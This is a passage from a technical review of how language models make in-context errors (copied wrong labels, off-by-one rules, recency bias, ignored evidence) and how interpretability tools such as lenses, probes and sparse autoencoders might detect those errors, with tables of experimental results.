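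Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find where this happened, recording how often the partly processed state favoured the true label. They compared each label's probability with its usual value across the dataset to remove any constant preference for one label. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped ones.

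They then removed different components after layer 16:

| Components removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, swapped labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLP layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the late attention heads recovered almost as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, so the wrong labels seem to have most of their effect through those heads.

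The next step was to find the heads responsible. Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which a model sorts objects into plants, sports and animals, again with swapped labels. For a new object $x$, let $A_i$ be a head's attention to the label of example $i$, and let $L$ be the number of possible labels. They scored each head by

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class as }x}A_i\;-\;\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}}A_i$$

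A head scores highly if, on reaching "beet", it attends to the labels that followed "tomato" and "garlic" rather than those that followed animals. Halawi and colleagues call such heads false induction heads when they also promote the wrong labels they attend to. The five highest-scoring heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was close to zero.

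Setting the outputs of those five heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels across the 14 datasets. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap.

This is good causal evidence for copying, especially because the researchers chose the heads using a toy task and then tested them on real tasks. But copying is only part of the explanation, since most of the gap remained. When only half the labels in a prompt were wrong, removing the heads closed 15% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head's output disrupted later layers.

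These heads use the meaning of the input to find which label to copy. A simple induction head couldn't find the label for "beet" because the word has not appeared before, so there is no earlier token to match.

After 40 consistently swapped labels, the next label is very likely to be swapped too. A model that had fully learned the swap would give the true label only when it misread the input. GPT-J still gave the true label 37% of the time. It therefore followed the examples too little to predict the next label well, even though it followed them too much for a user who wanted true labels.

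Prior expectations could explain why the model only partly followed the swapped labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", and again swapped them, the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The correct answers those layers gave with the original labels seem to depend on what the words ordinarily mean, and later attention heads then partly override those answers with the mapping in the prompt.

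### Heads that carry a rule

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested newer models on a task that rules out copying an answer. Their prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum such as 3+3. They never used the required answer, here 7, as the answer to an earlier sum. All six models learned to add one, and they did better with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, both from 2024, were nearly perfect with eight examples.

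Ye and colleagues traced this behaviour in Gemma-2 9B by copying activations from a run on ordinary sums into a run on the altered ones. They propose that the model works as follows:

1. At the equals sign of each example, its early layers favour the ordinary sum.
2. At the answer that follows, heads that attend to the previous token register that the written answer is different.
3. At the last equals sign, another group of heads retrieves this difference and changes the new answer accordingly.

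The arrangement resembles an induction circuit, but the later heads, which Ye and colleagues call function induction heads, retrieve a rule instead of a token. Each head supplies only part of the rule. For an input $x$, one head promotes $x+1$, another suppresses $x-1$, and a third promotes every digit greater than $x$. When the researchers added the outputs of nine such heads while the model processed a prompt that only repeated digits, the combined effect was to add one.

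With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of the altered sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

This makes it more plausible that a model would also pick up a consistent off-by-one error in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, although Ye and colleagues did not put their examples in the model's own turns.

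The same six heads also help the model with useful tasks, including a simple letter-shifting cipher and addition in base 8. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that disabling heads to make a model more truthful could damage its ability to learn legitimate rules. This is consistent with the small loss Halawi and colleagues found on correct labels, because their tests used familiar classifications that the model could handle without learning a new rule.

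An observer could also use the last digits in a base-8 addition problem to predict when Gemma-2 9B would probably be wrong and what it would write. Some sums have the same digits in base 8 as in decimal, such as 60+16=76. Others differ, such as 25+16, which is 43 in base 8 but 41 in decimal. After 32 examples, the model correctly answered 93% of the sums with the same digits in both bases. When the last digits added up to ten or more, it answered only 14% correctly and gave the decimal answer in 83% of cases.

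This error seems to come from a familiar rule that the examples only partly replaced, because the model had not learned when the adjustment applies. We would not expect this error if the model were copying from the examples.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

A head can cause errors even if few-shot learning doesn't mostly depend on heads of that kind. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and the heads that supply function vectors, one group at a time, and measured accuracy on few-shot tasks. Accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. The two groups overlapped little, and the function-vector heads tended to be slightly deeper in the network.

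Function-vector heads and induction heads are not sharply distinct, since each group also scored relatively high on the measure used to identify the other. Ye and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during pretraining, which may explain the resemblance. Disabling one group could therefore remove some of the other group's function too.

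The results of disabling heads also depend on how in-context learning is measured. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored it by how much a model's predictions improved later in the text, and found that disabling most other heads raised the score. Damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more room for the context to improve them, so a worse model can appear to learn more from its context. Few-shot accuracy avoids this problem. The paper also cautions that the effects of disabling several heads don't simply add up, which applies to few-shot accuracy too.

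If few-shot accuracy depends mainly on a representation of the task, many few-shot errors may come from representing the wrong task, or a mixture of tasks, rather than from copying a label. But the attention heads that matter for accuracy may not be the ones that cause bias. An experimenter could test this by shuffling the examples in each prompt, disabling one group of heads at a time, and measuring how strongly the last label still influences the answer.

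The term "function-vector head" may also cover more than one mechanism. In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found their function induction heads in layers 29 to 31, while an earlier study had found function-vector heads only before layer 20.

### Starting beliefs and updates in coin tosses

An experimenter can calculate the right answer at every step in a series of coin tosses. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin tosses in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* to separate a model's prior expectation from the way it updates. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters.

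In the first test, every model favoured heads across 50 differently worded prompts that contained no earlier coin tosses. Some models split "tails" into two tokens but keep "heads" as one, which suggests that "heads" is more common in training text, so the preference may be common-token bias. When the prompt stated how often the coin lands on heads, base models generally still gave heads a probability of 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

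Actual tosses had more effect. Three tosses considerably improved the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate. In the Pythia family, larger models were no better at learning from the tosses, and the 12-billion-parameter model was mostly worse than smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most deviations come from poor priors. Their own analysis of the updates makes me doubt the second part. They gave models 100 tosses in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through, and fitted a learner that keeps running counts of heads, $\alpha$, and tails, $\beta$:

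$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+\mathbf{1}[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+\mathbf{1}[\text{tails}],\qquad p(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin that never changes. A lower $\gamma$ makes the learner forget old tosses. In a long sequence, the latest toss gets a share of $1-\gamma$ in the prediction:

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Share of the latest toss |
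|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 9% |

For a coin whose bias never changes, ordinary Bayesian updating would give the latest of 100 tosses about 1% of the total weight. The values fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give it much more, which is recency bias. If those values also held for a fair coin, the model would on average assign heads a probability of 77% after a head and 23% after a tail, so an observer could predict the error from the last toss alone.

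Some forgetting was sensible in this experiment because the coin changed, so the values may overstate how much a model forgets with a stable coin. A learner that forgets old tosses also forgets its prior. With a $\gamma$ of 0.88, the prior keeps about 8% of its original weight after 20 tosses and almost none after 100. Poor priors can explain errors with few or no examples, but if forgetting on this scale is general, they can't explain the errors that remain after 100. Those errors would come from predictions that depend on too few recent tosses. Forgetting would also explain why Falck and colleagues found GPT-3.5 insufficiently certain after many tosses.

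Gupta and colleagues also found that the total attention Llama-3.1-8B gave to a block of tosses had almost no correlation with the quality of its estimate. This counts against the idea that more attention to an example means more influence, but a few attention heads could copy strongly without it showing in the total.

### Evidence in the prompt that doesn't determine the answer

Prior expectations can also outweigh a fact that the prompt states plainly. In out-of-context hallucination, a model makes a claim that the evidence in its prompt doesn't support. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this failure with successful and failed rule-following in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

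The first test was whether the models represent what a passage is for. When the same sentence served as a rule in one prompt and as evidence in another, a probe could distinguish the two uses, even in prompts with new wording. Chen and colleagues argue that a model can represent this information without it controlling what the model writes.

One experiment measured how much the rule or the evidence controlled the response by removing the part of each attention layer's output that came directly from the tokens of that rule or evidence. After the removal, responses that had followed a required format still did so at most 5% of the time, and facts that had matched the evidence still did in 10–17% of cases.

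Another test used real hallucinations from RAGTruth, a collection of annotated model outputs, and restarted generation just before each false fact. The three models stated the supported fact about 62% of the time with the evidence's contribution intact, and 8–14% of the time without it. The evidence therefore made the right answer more likely even where a model had previously made an error.

Chen and colleagues then added the contribution back at increasing strength for choices the models got wrong. The table shows how often the right token became the model's top choice. The gap is the difference in log-probability, before the intervention, between the right token and the most likely other token.

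| Kind of failure | Gap | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | −14.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contradicting evidence in test tasks | −3.0 | 28% | 42% | 39% |
| Real hallucinations | −5.4 | 10% | 33% | 33% |
| Real hallucinations, random direction added | −5.4 | 5% | 5% | 3% |

A gap of −3.0 means the rival was about 20 times as probable as the right token, while a gap of −14.6 means it was about two million times as probable. Stronger evidence could overcome many of the smaller gaps, but none of the attempted fixes worked for the broken rules.

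In the evidence tasks, this looks like underreaction to the context, the opposite of what happens when a model copies a wrong label. It would fit a strong prior, but the study didn't trace the rival token's support, which could have come from a familiar fact or from the model's own earlier sentences. Chen and colleagues measured which tokens the models chose, not whether the models' probabilities matched how often they were right. The experiment therefore shows how context can be outweighed, but not that the models were miscalibrated.

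### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the four explanations on these tests. "Untested" means none of the experiments described here checked the prediction in a pretrained language model. A failed prediction means only that an explanation isn't the whole cause, since several mechanisms can operate in the same model.

| Explanation | Wrong labels | Reordered examples | More examples | Disabled heads |
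|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying circuits | Matching examples promote the wrong label. Tested: fits. | No change, unless heads attend more to late examples. Untested for particular heads. | Each wrong label adds to the effect. Tested: fits. | Removing copying heads weakens the effect. Tested: closes 39% of the gap. |
| Inference about a source | The model switches once the examples outweigh its prior. Tested: GPT-J switched only partly. | No change if the order means nothing. Tested: simple version fails, as late examples count more. | The prior matters less and less. Tested: fits at first, but errors remain after 100 tosses. | No prediction until someone finds the heads that carry the belief. Untested. |
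| Implicit optimiser | The model learns the new rule and applies it to new inputs. Tested: fits, as would other ways of learning a rule. | No change for one summed step; late examples may count more if updates run one by one. Untested for a known algorithm. | Over- or underreaction that depends on the number of examples. Partly tested: the pattern varies by dataset. | Removing the heads that carry the rule restores the old rule. Tested: fits, without showing an optimiser. |
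| Separate confidence machinery | Confidence changes, but the top answer doesn't. Tested: fails. | Confidence changes, but the top answer doesn't. Tested: fails. | Rescaling all the logits corrects the error. Tested: mostly fails. | Confidence changes, but the top answer doesn't. Untested in few-shot prompts. |

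## How well interpretability tools can detect these errors

Researchers have so far mostly used experiments to look for the causes of errors that had already appeared. People who rely on a model would rather be warned while it is still generating text. All four explanations locate the error in the network's internal computation, so a tool that reads this computation might be able to provide that warning.

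To be useful, an interpretability tool should flag an error before it appears in the text and work on kinds of questions that its developers didn't use to build it. It should also do better than a detector that uses only the model's output probabilities, which are much easier to obtain.

### How accurate a detector needs to be

When errors are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 2% of them are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims will flag 16 of the 20 errors and 49 of the 980 correct claims. Only 16 of its 65 flags, about one in four, point to a real error. If half the claims were wrong, as in some benchmarks, about 94% of its flags would be right.

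Most studies report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if only a small share of the claims it flags are wrong. The table shows this for the same 1,000 claims. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong claims follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the detector flags 5% of the correct claims.

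| AUROC | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4 | 49 | 7% |
| 0.83 | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| 0.91 | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 0.96 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

Comparing a detector's score with the model's output probabilities also shows whether the detector has found a predictable error. A network computes its activations from the context, so a score based on them is a feature of the context, like $c(x)$ in the earlier definition. If the score predicts which answers are right among answers with the same probability, the model's probabilities contain a predictable error. A score that adds no information beyond the probabilities doesn't reveal such an error, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones well.

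Because pretraining minimizes log loss, a simple detector should add little to a pretrained model's next-token predictions, as argued earlier. A detector could still help after post-training, on text the model generated itself, or when predicting whether a whole answer will be right.

*Prompt Embedding Probes* distinguishes detecting errors before the model generates its answer from detecting them after it has processed the answer. Only the earlier kind is a forecast, and chance limits its accuracy because a model that samples its answers may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore trains a detector to estimate the probability that the model will answer a given prompt wrongly. If a test has equal numbers of arithmetic questions, each with a 10% chance of a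 wrong answer, and questions about birthdays, each with a 50% chance, a detector that estimates these probabilities exactly has an AUROC of only 0.74, because it can't predict which sampled answers will be wrong.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens might catch the overwriting that Halawi and colleagues found with swapped labels, where predictions read from GPT-J's middle layers matched the true label more often than its output did. A monitor could apply the lens at each layer and flag cases where the middle layers and the output disagree.

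Late layers can overwrite correct early guesses, but they also correct poor ones, so disagreement between early and late layers doesn't necessarily mean that the output is wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 error detectors, including DoLa, which contrasts the scores of early and late layers. DoLa's AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.62 on six datasets. Late overwriting may therefore be a poor general sign of error, even if it is easy to see in prompts with swapped labels.

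The logit lens also assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) instead applies a small correction to each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. But if late layers regularly replace a right answer with a particular wrong one, the correction can learn to predict the wrong answer from the middle layers, which could hide the fact that the right answer was overwritten.

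Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a similar problem. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, they found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer's state, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

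$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or any later one, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The lens ranks the words that an internal state tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

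In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither. In another example, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. A monitor could use such readouts to find cases where the model reaches a correct intermediate result but writes an answer that contradicts it, though a few examples don't establish how often this would work.

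The lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It also averages over contexts, so if an internal direction makes a word more likely in half of them and less likely in the other half, the two effects cancel. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses the further error from approximating a nonlinear network with a linear map.

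A more serious limitation is that a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared among the top readouts only when the question asked for the part of speech. Copying a repeated phrase could be equally automatic, in which case the lens might show the phrase but not that the model was copying it.

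### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a fitted weight and turns the total into a probability of error. Researchers fit the weights on answers they have already marked as right or wrong. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that a linear probe is preferable to a larger one because it can only use what the activations already represent linearly, while a larger probe could compute the target itself.

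Other probes can be trained without answers marked right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. The probes need only a single run. If this works, it could reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a fluent answer.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite work by Orgad and colleagues, among others, as evidence that models encode errors before the errors appear in their output. But they argue that many test sets make detectors look better than they are, because the prompt contains prepared right and wrong answers. On one of these test sets, HaluEval, a control that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any model's activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in the activations between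 upper layers, reached 0.96. When the model wrote its own responses to the same questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

These are some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu implemented SAPLMA, a detector from 2023, as a linear probe on the activations of one layer at the last token. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, along with prepared answers. In the other two datasets, models wrote the responses.

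| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Classifier on token log-probabilities | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Wording only | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

On HaluBench, both supervised probes clearly outperformed the classifier that used only token probabilities. DRIFT's average over twelve models was 0.88. On RAGTruth, where the errors are claims that a source passage doesn't support, neither probe did better than guessing. Semantic entropy probes did not beat the log-probability classifier on any of the three datasets.

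The exact figures may be unreliable because the study's text contradicts its results table. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the wording control performed at chance on HaluBench, but their table gives it 0.77. They also write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table gives 0.78 to a detector that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is right, there is a useful signal on RAGTruth that the two supervised probes missed.

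Probes also transferred poorly to new data. DRIFT trained on HaluBench had an AUROC of 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually gave wrong answers lower risk scores than right ones. In these results, even when DRIFT was trained and tested on HaluBench, it scored 0.80, not 0.91.

DRIFT and SAPLMA both use activations from the finished response, so neither forecasts an error in the sense required here. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) points out that a probe could run at every step instead. The network computes its internal state before the program selects the next token, which leaves a short time to stop a false statement. A probe that works on complete answers may be less accurate while the statement is unfinished.

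### Measuring doubt without marked errors

If probes transfer poorly because they learn the peculiarities of their training set, a detector built without marked answers might do better. Braun, Loose and colleagues built one from the Jacobian lens in *U-Space* (2026). They collected words that express doubt or certainty, in four groups: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each group, they used the lens to find the internal directions linked to these words, then subtracted the certainty direction from the doubt direction.

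The method measures how strongly the model's state points in the four resulting directions after the model finishes its reasoning and just before it writes its final answer. It multiplies this value by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens. The score can therefore signal a possible error in the final answer before the model writes it, though the reasoning may already contain the mistake.

Braun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with questions on mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so they also compared answers of similar length with each other. The table gives the average AUROC:

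| Detector | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the output | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Supervised internal direction | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Braun and colleagues' score | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Counting tokens worked almost as well as every other method until the researchers controlled for length. Their own score was the best in both columns of the table, but it also includes token entropy, so the internal part contributes less than it appears to. Among answers of similar length, the internal part alone averaged 0.67, compared with 0.66 for entropy. It was clearly better than entropy on Magistral and worse on Qwen. Combining the two helped on all three models, so the internal state seems to contain some information that average entropy lacks.

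Braun and colleagues also report that their score transfers more reliably than supervised detectors do. But an AUROC of 0.71 is far too low for the example with 2% errors, where only about one flag in fourteen would be right. Braun and colleagues caution that the score is not a calibrated safety detector and shouldn't replace independent checks.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an intervention can change a model's answer. They applied the Jacobian lens to the last ten layers, just before the answer began, and picked the word that ranked first in the most layers. They then pushed the activations toward or away from that word, increasingly hard, until the meaning of the answer changed. The answer's margin is the smallest push that changed its meaning.

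Wrong answers had smaller margins on average in all three models and on all five datasets. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Margin | Token entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 0.670 | 0.817 | 0.815 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.725 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.576 |

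The margin did worse than token entropy on three of the five datasets. Adding it to entropy helped most on SciQ and slightly reduced the score on MedQA. Measuring the margin also requires up to 100 more attempts under different pushes after the model's normal answer, so it is more useful for studying errors than for warning about them.

To test whether the margin reflects knowledge, Komanduri and colleagues fine-tuned the models on facts about certain entities. For questions that Llama answered correctly only after this training, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, margins rose almost as much for entities left out of the training (0.016) as for those included (0.018). Fine-tuning can evidently make answers harder to change without adding the relevant knowledge.

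### Sparse features and attribution graphs

These scores estimate whether an answer is wrong but don't identify the step that went wrong. Sparse autoencoders try to break an activation vector $x$ into parts that people can interpret:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength in the current context. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so only a few are active for each token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text or one step of the computation.

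Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features for copying in models with up to 2 billion parameters. In a two-layer model, for example, one feature became active when "board" had followed the current token earlier in the context. In a million tokens of text, the researchers found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive. In many of these places, another token was more likely to come next.

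Monitoring such features could be more useful than monitoring whole attention heads. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles, so high activity in a head doesn't necessarily mean that it is copying. They also found that some induction heads respond mainly to long matches and others to short ones. Strong influence from short-match heads on a prediction might be a warning sign, because short matches occur by chance more often.

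But a copying feature is also active during correct copying, so a monitor would still have to decide whether the copy belongs in the text. The decomposition also loses information. When Kissane and colleagues replaced one layer's attention output in Gemma-2B with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the reconstruction preserved 75% of that output's contribution to the model's predictions, as measured by loss. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

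Sparse features are computed from the model's activations, so they can't add information about an error that the activations lack. A simple probe trained directly on the activations, with enough relevant examples, might therefore detect the error as well or better. The advantage of features is that a person can see which ones contributed to a warning.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the output for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with interpretable features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The graph could help them find which step went wrong. For example, a model might have a feature for familiar names that suppresses its tendency to say "I don't know". If that feature responds to a name the model has seen often but knows little about, the model may invent an answer. *Do I Know This Entity?*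 (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which Komanduri and colleagues cite, studies internal directions linked to this kind of recognition.

Braun and colleagues describe a method that uses attribution graphs to check reasoning. It classifies features of the graphs and uses them to guide interventions.

Such graphs rely on simplifications that can hide the causes of in-context errors. Kissane and colleagues' version, for example, fixes the attention patterns and the LayerNorm scale at their values for the prompt. The graph then shows which token a head copied but not why the head attended to it, which is often the main question about an in-context error. Fixing the scale also hides most of the effect of entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence mainly by changing that scale.

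### Why detection doesn't explain an error

A probe can predict errors by recognising difficult questions. In the earlier example, a probe that only distinguished arithmetic from birthdays would score 0.74, as high as a perfect forecast and higher than many of the results above. It would contain no information about copying, learning or overconfidence. HaluBench mixes questions from several domains, so part of a probe's score there could come from recognising the more difficult domains.

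To check whether a tool detects errors rather than length or difficulty, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers to similar questions, or several answers to the same question. Braun and colleagues partly did this by controlling for length. With that control, the supervised direction in their comparison lost more than five percentage points, which suggests that length or difficulty explained some of its success.

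A detector can work without access to the model that made the error. *Grounding Probes* uses the activations of an observer model as it processes a response, whichever model wrote it. If such a probe detects a false claim, the evidence must be available from the text and its context, so the result would not show that the model that wrote the response internally represented any uncertainty about the claim.

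Interventions provide stronger evidence, but only about the effect they measure. When Braun and colleagues pushed activations along their doubt directions, the models could give hesitant answers even to simple questions. This shows that the directions influence how much doubt a model expresses, but not that they cause its wrong answers.

Later layers can also rebuild information that an experimenter has changed. Gurnee and colleagues split the internal vector for a concept into a part that the lens can express and a much larger remainder, then separately swapped each part for that of another concept. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they stopped later layers from changing the first part. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to reconstruct the concept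 in a form the model could report.

A signal that an experimenter removes at one layer may return at the next, which would make an important signal look irrelevant. Komanduri and colleagues therefore intervene on ten layers at once.

### What a monitor could look for

If a model treats its own text as evidence, writing a claim should raise its internal estimate that the claim is true, even without further reasoning. A monitor would need to measure that estimate before and after the model writes the claim, and check whether the model had registered the claim as its own. Researchers have found signals related to authorship, such as the surprise representation that G. and Lindsey studied. Gurnee and colleagues saw "BUT" in the lens when they inserted words into a model's answer that went against its preferences. Neither result shows how much a model relies on a claim it has written, so researchers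 still lack the main signal they need to test this explanation.

The warning sign of a copying error would be a strong push toward a repeated token that the rest of the network barely supports. Researchers have found many of the components needed to detect this, including induction features and the false induction heads that promote wrong labels. But anyone can count repeated phrases without access to the network, so a monitor based on induction features is useful only if it predicts harmful repetition better than that count, for example by distinguishing an accidental match in an essay from a chorus in a song.

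An implicit optimiser should store a temporary rule in the activations and update it as the model reads each example. Function vectors and function induction heads carry information about tasks and rules. When Gemma-2 9B makes base-8 errors, a monitor might detect that the decimal rule is still controlling the answer, whether or not gradient descent produced that rule. Detecting an optimisation step of the wrong size is harder, because researchers haven't identified the loss or the step size in any pretrained language model.

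The most specific candidate signals for interpretability tools come from separate confidence machinery. Researchers can record the activity of entropy neurons and of the components that inflate stated confidence in smaller models, as well as the confidence information that Gemma stores after an answer. The evidence for the attention heads that CoCHI selects is weaker. However, if a component inflates every probability in the same way, developers can correct the output without looking inside the network. An internal monitor would help only if it could detect when confidence was too high for a particular answer. Gemma's stored confidence information isn't known to make this possible, since the model's stated confidence was no better than its token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.
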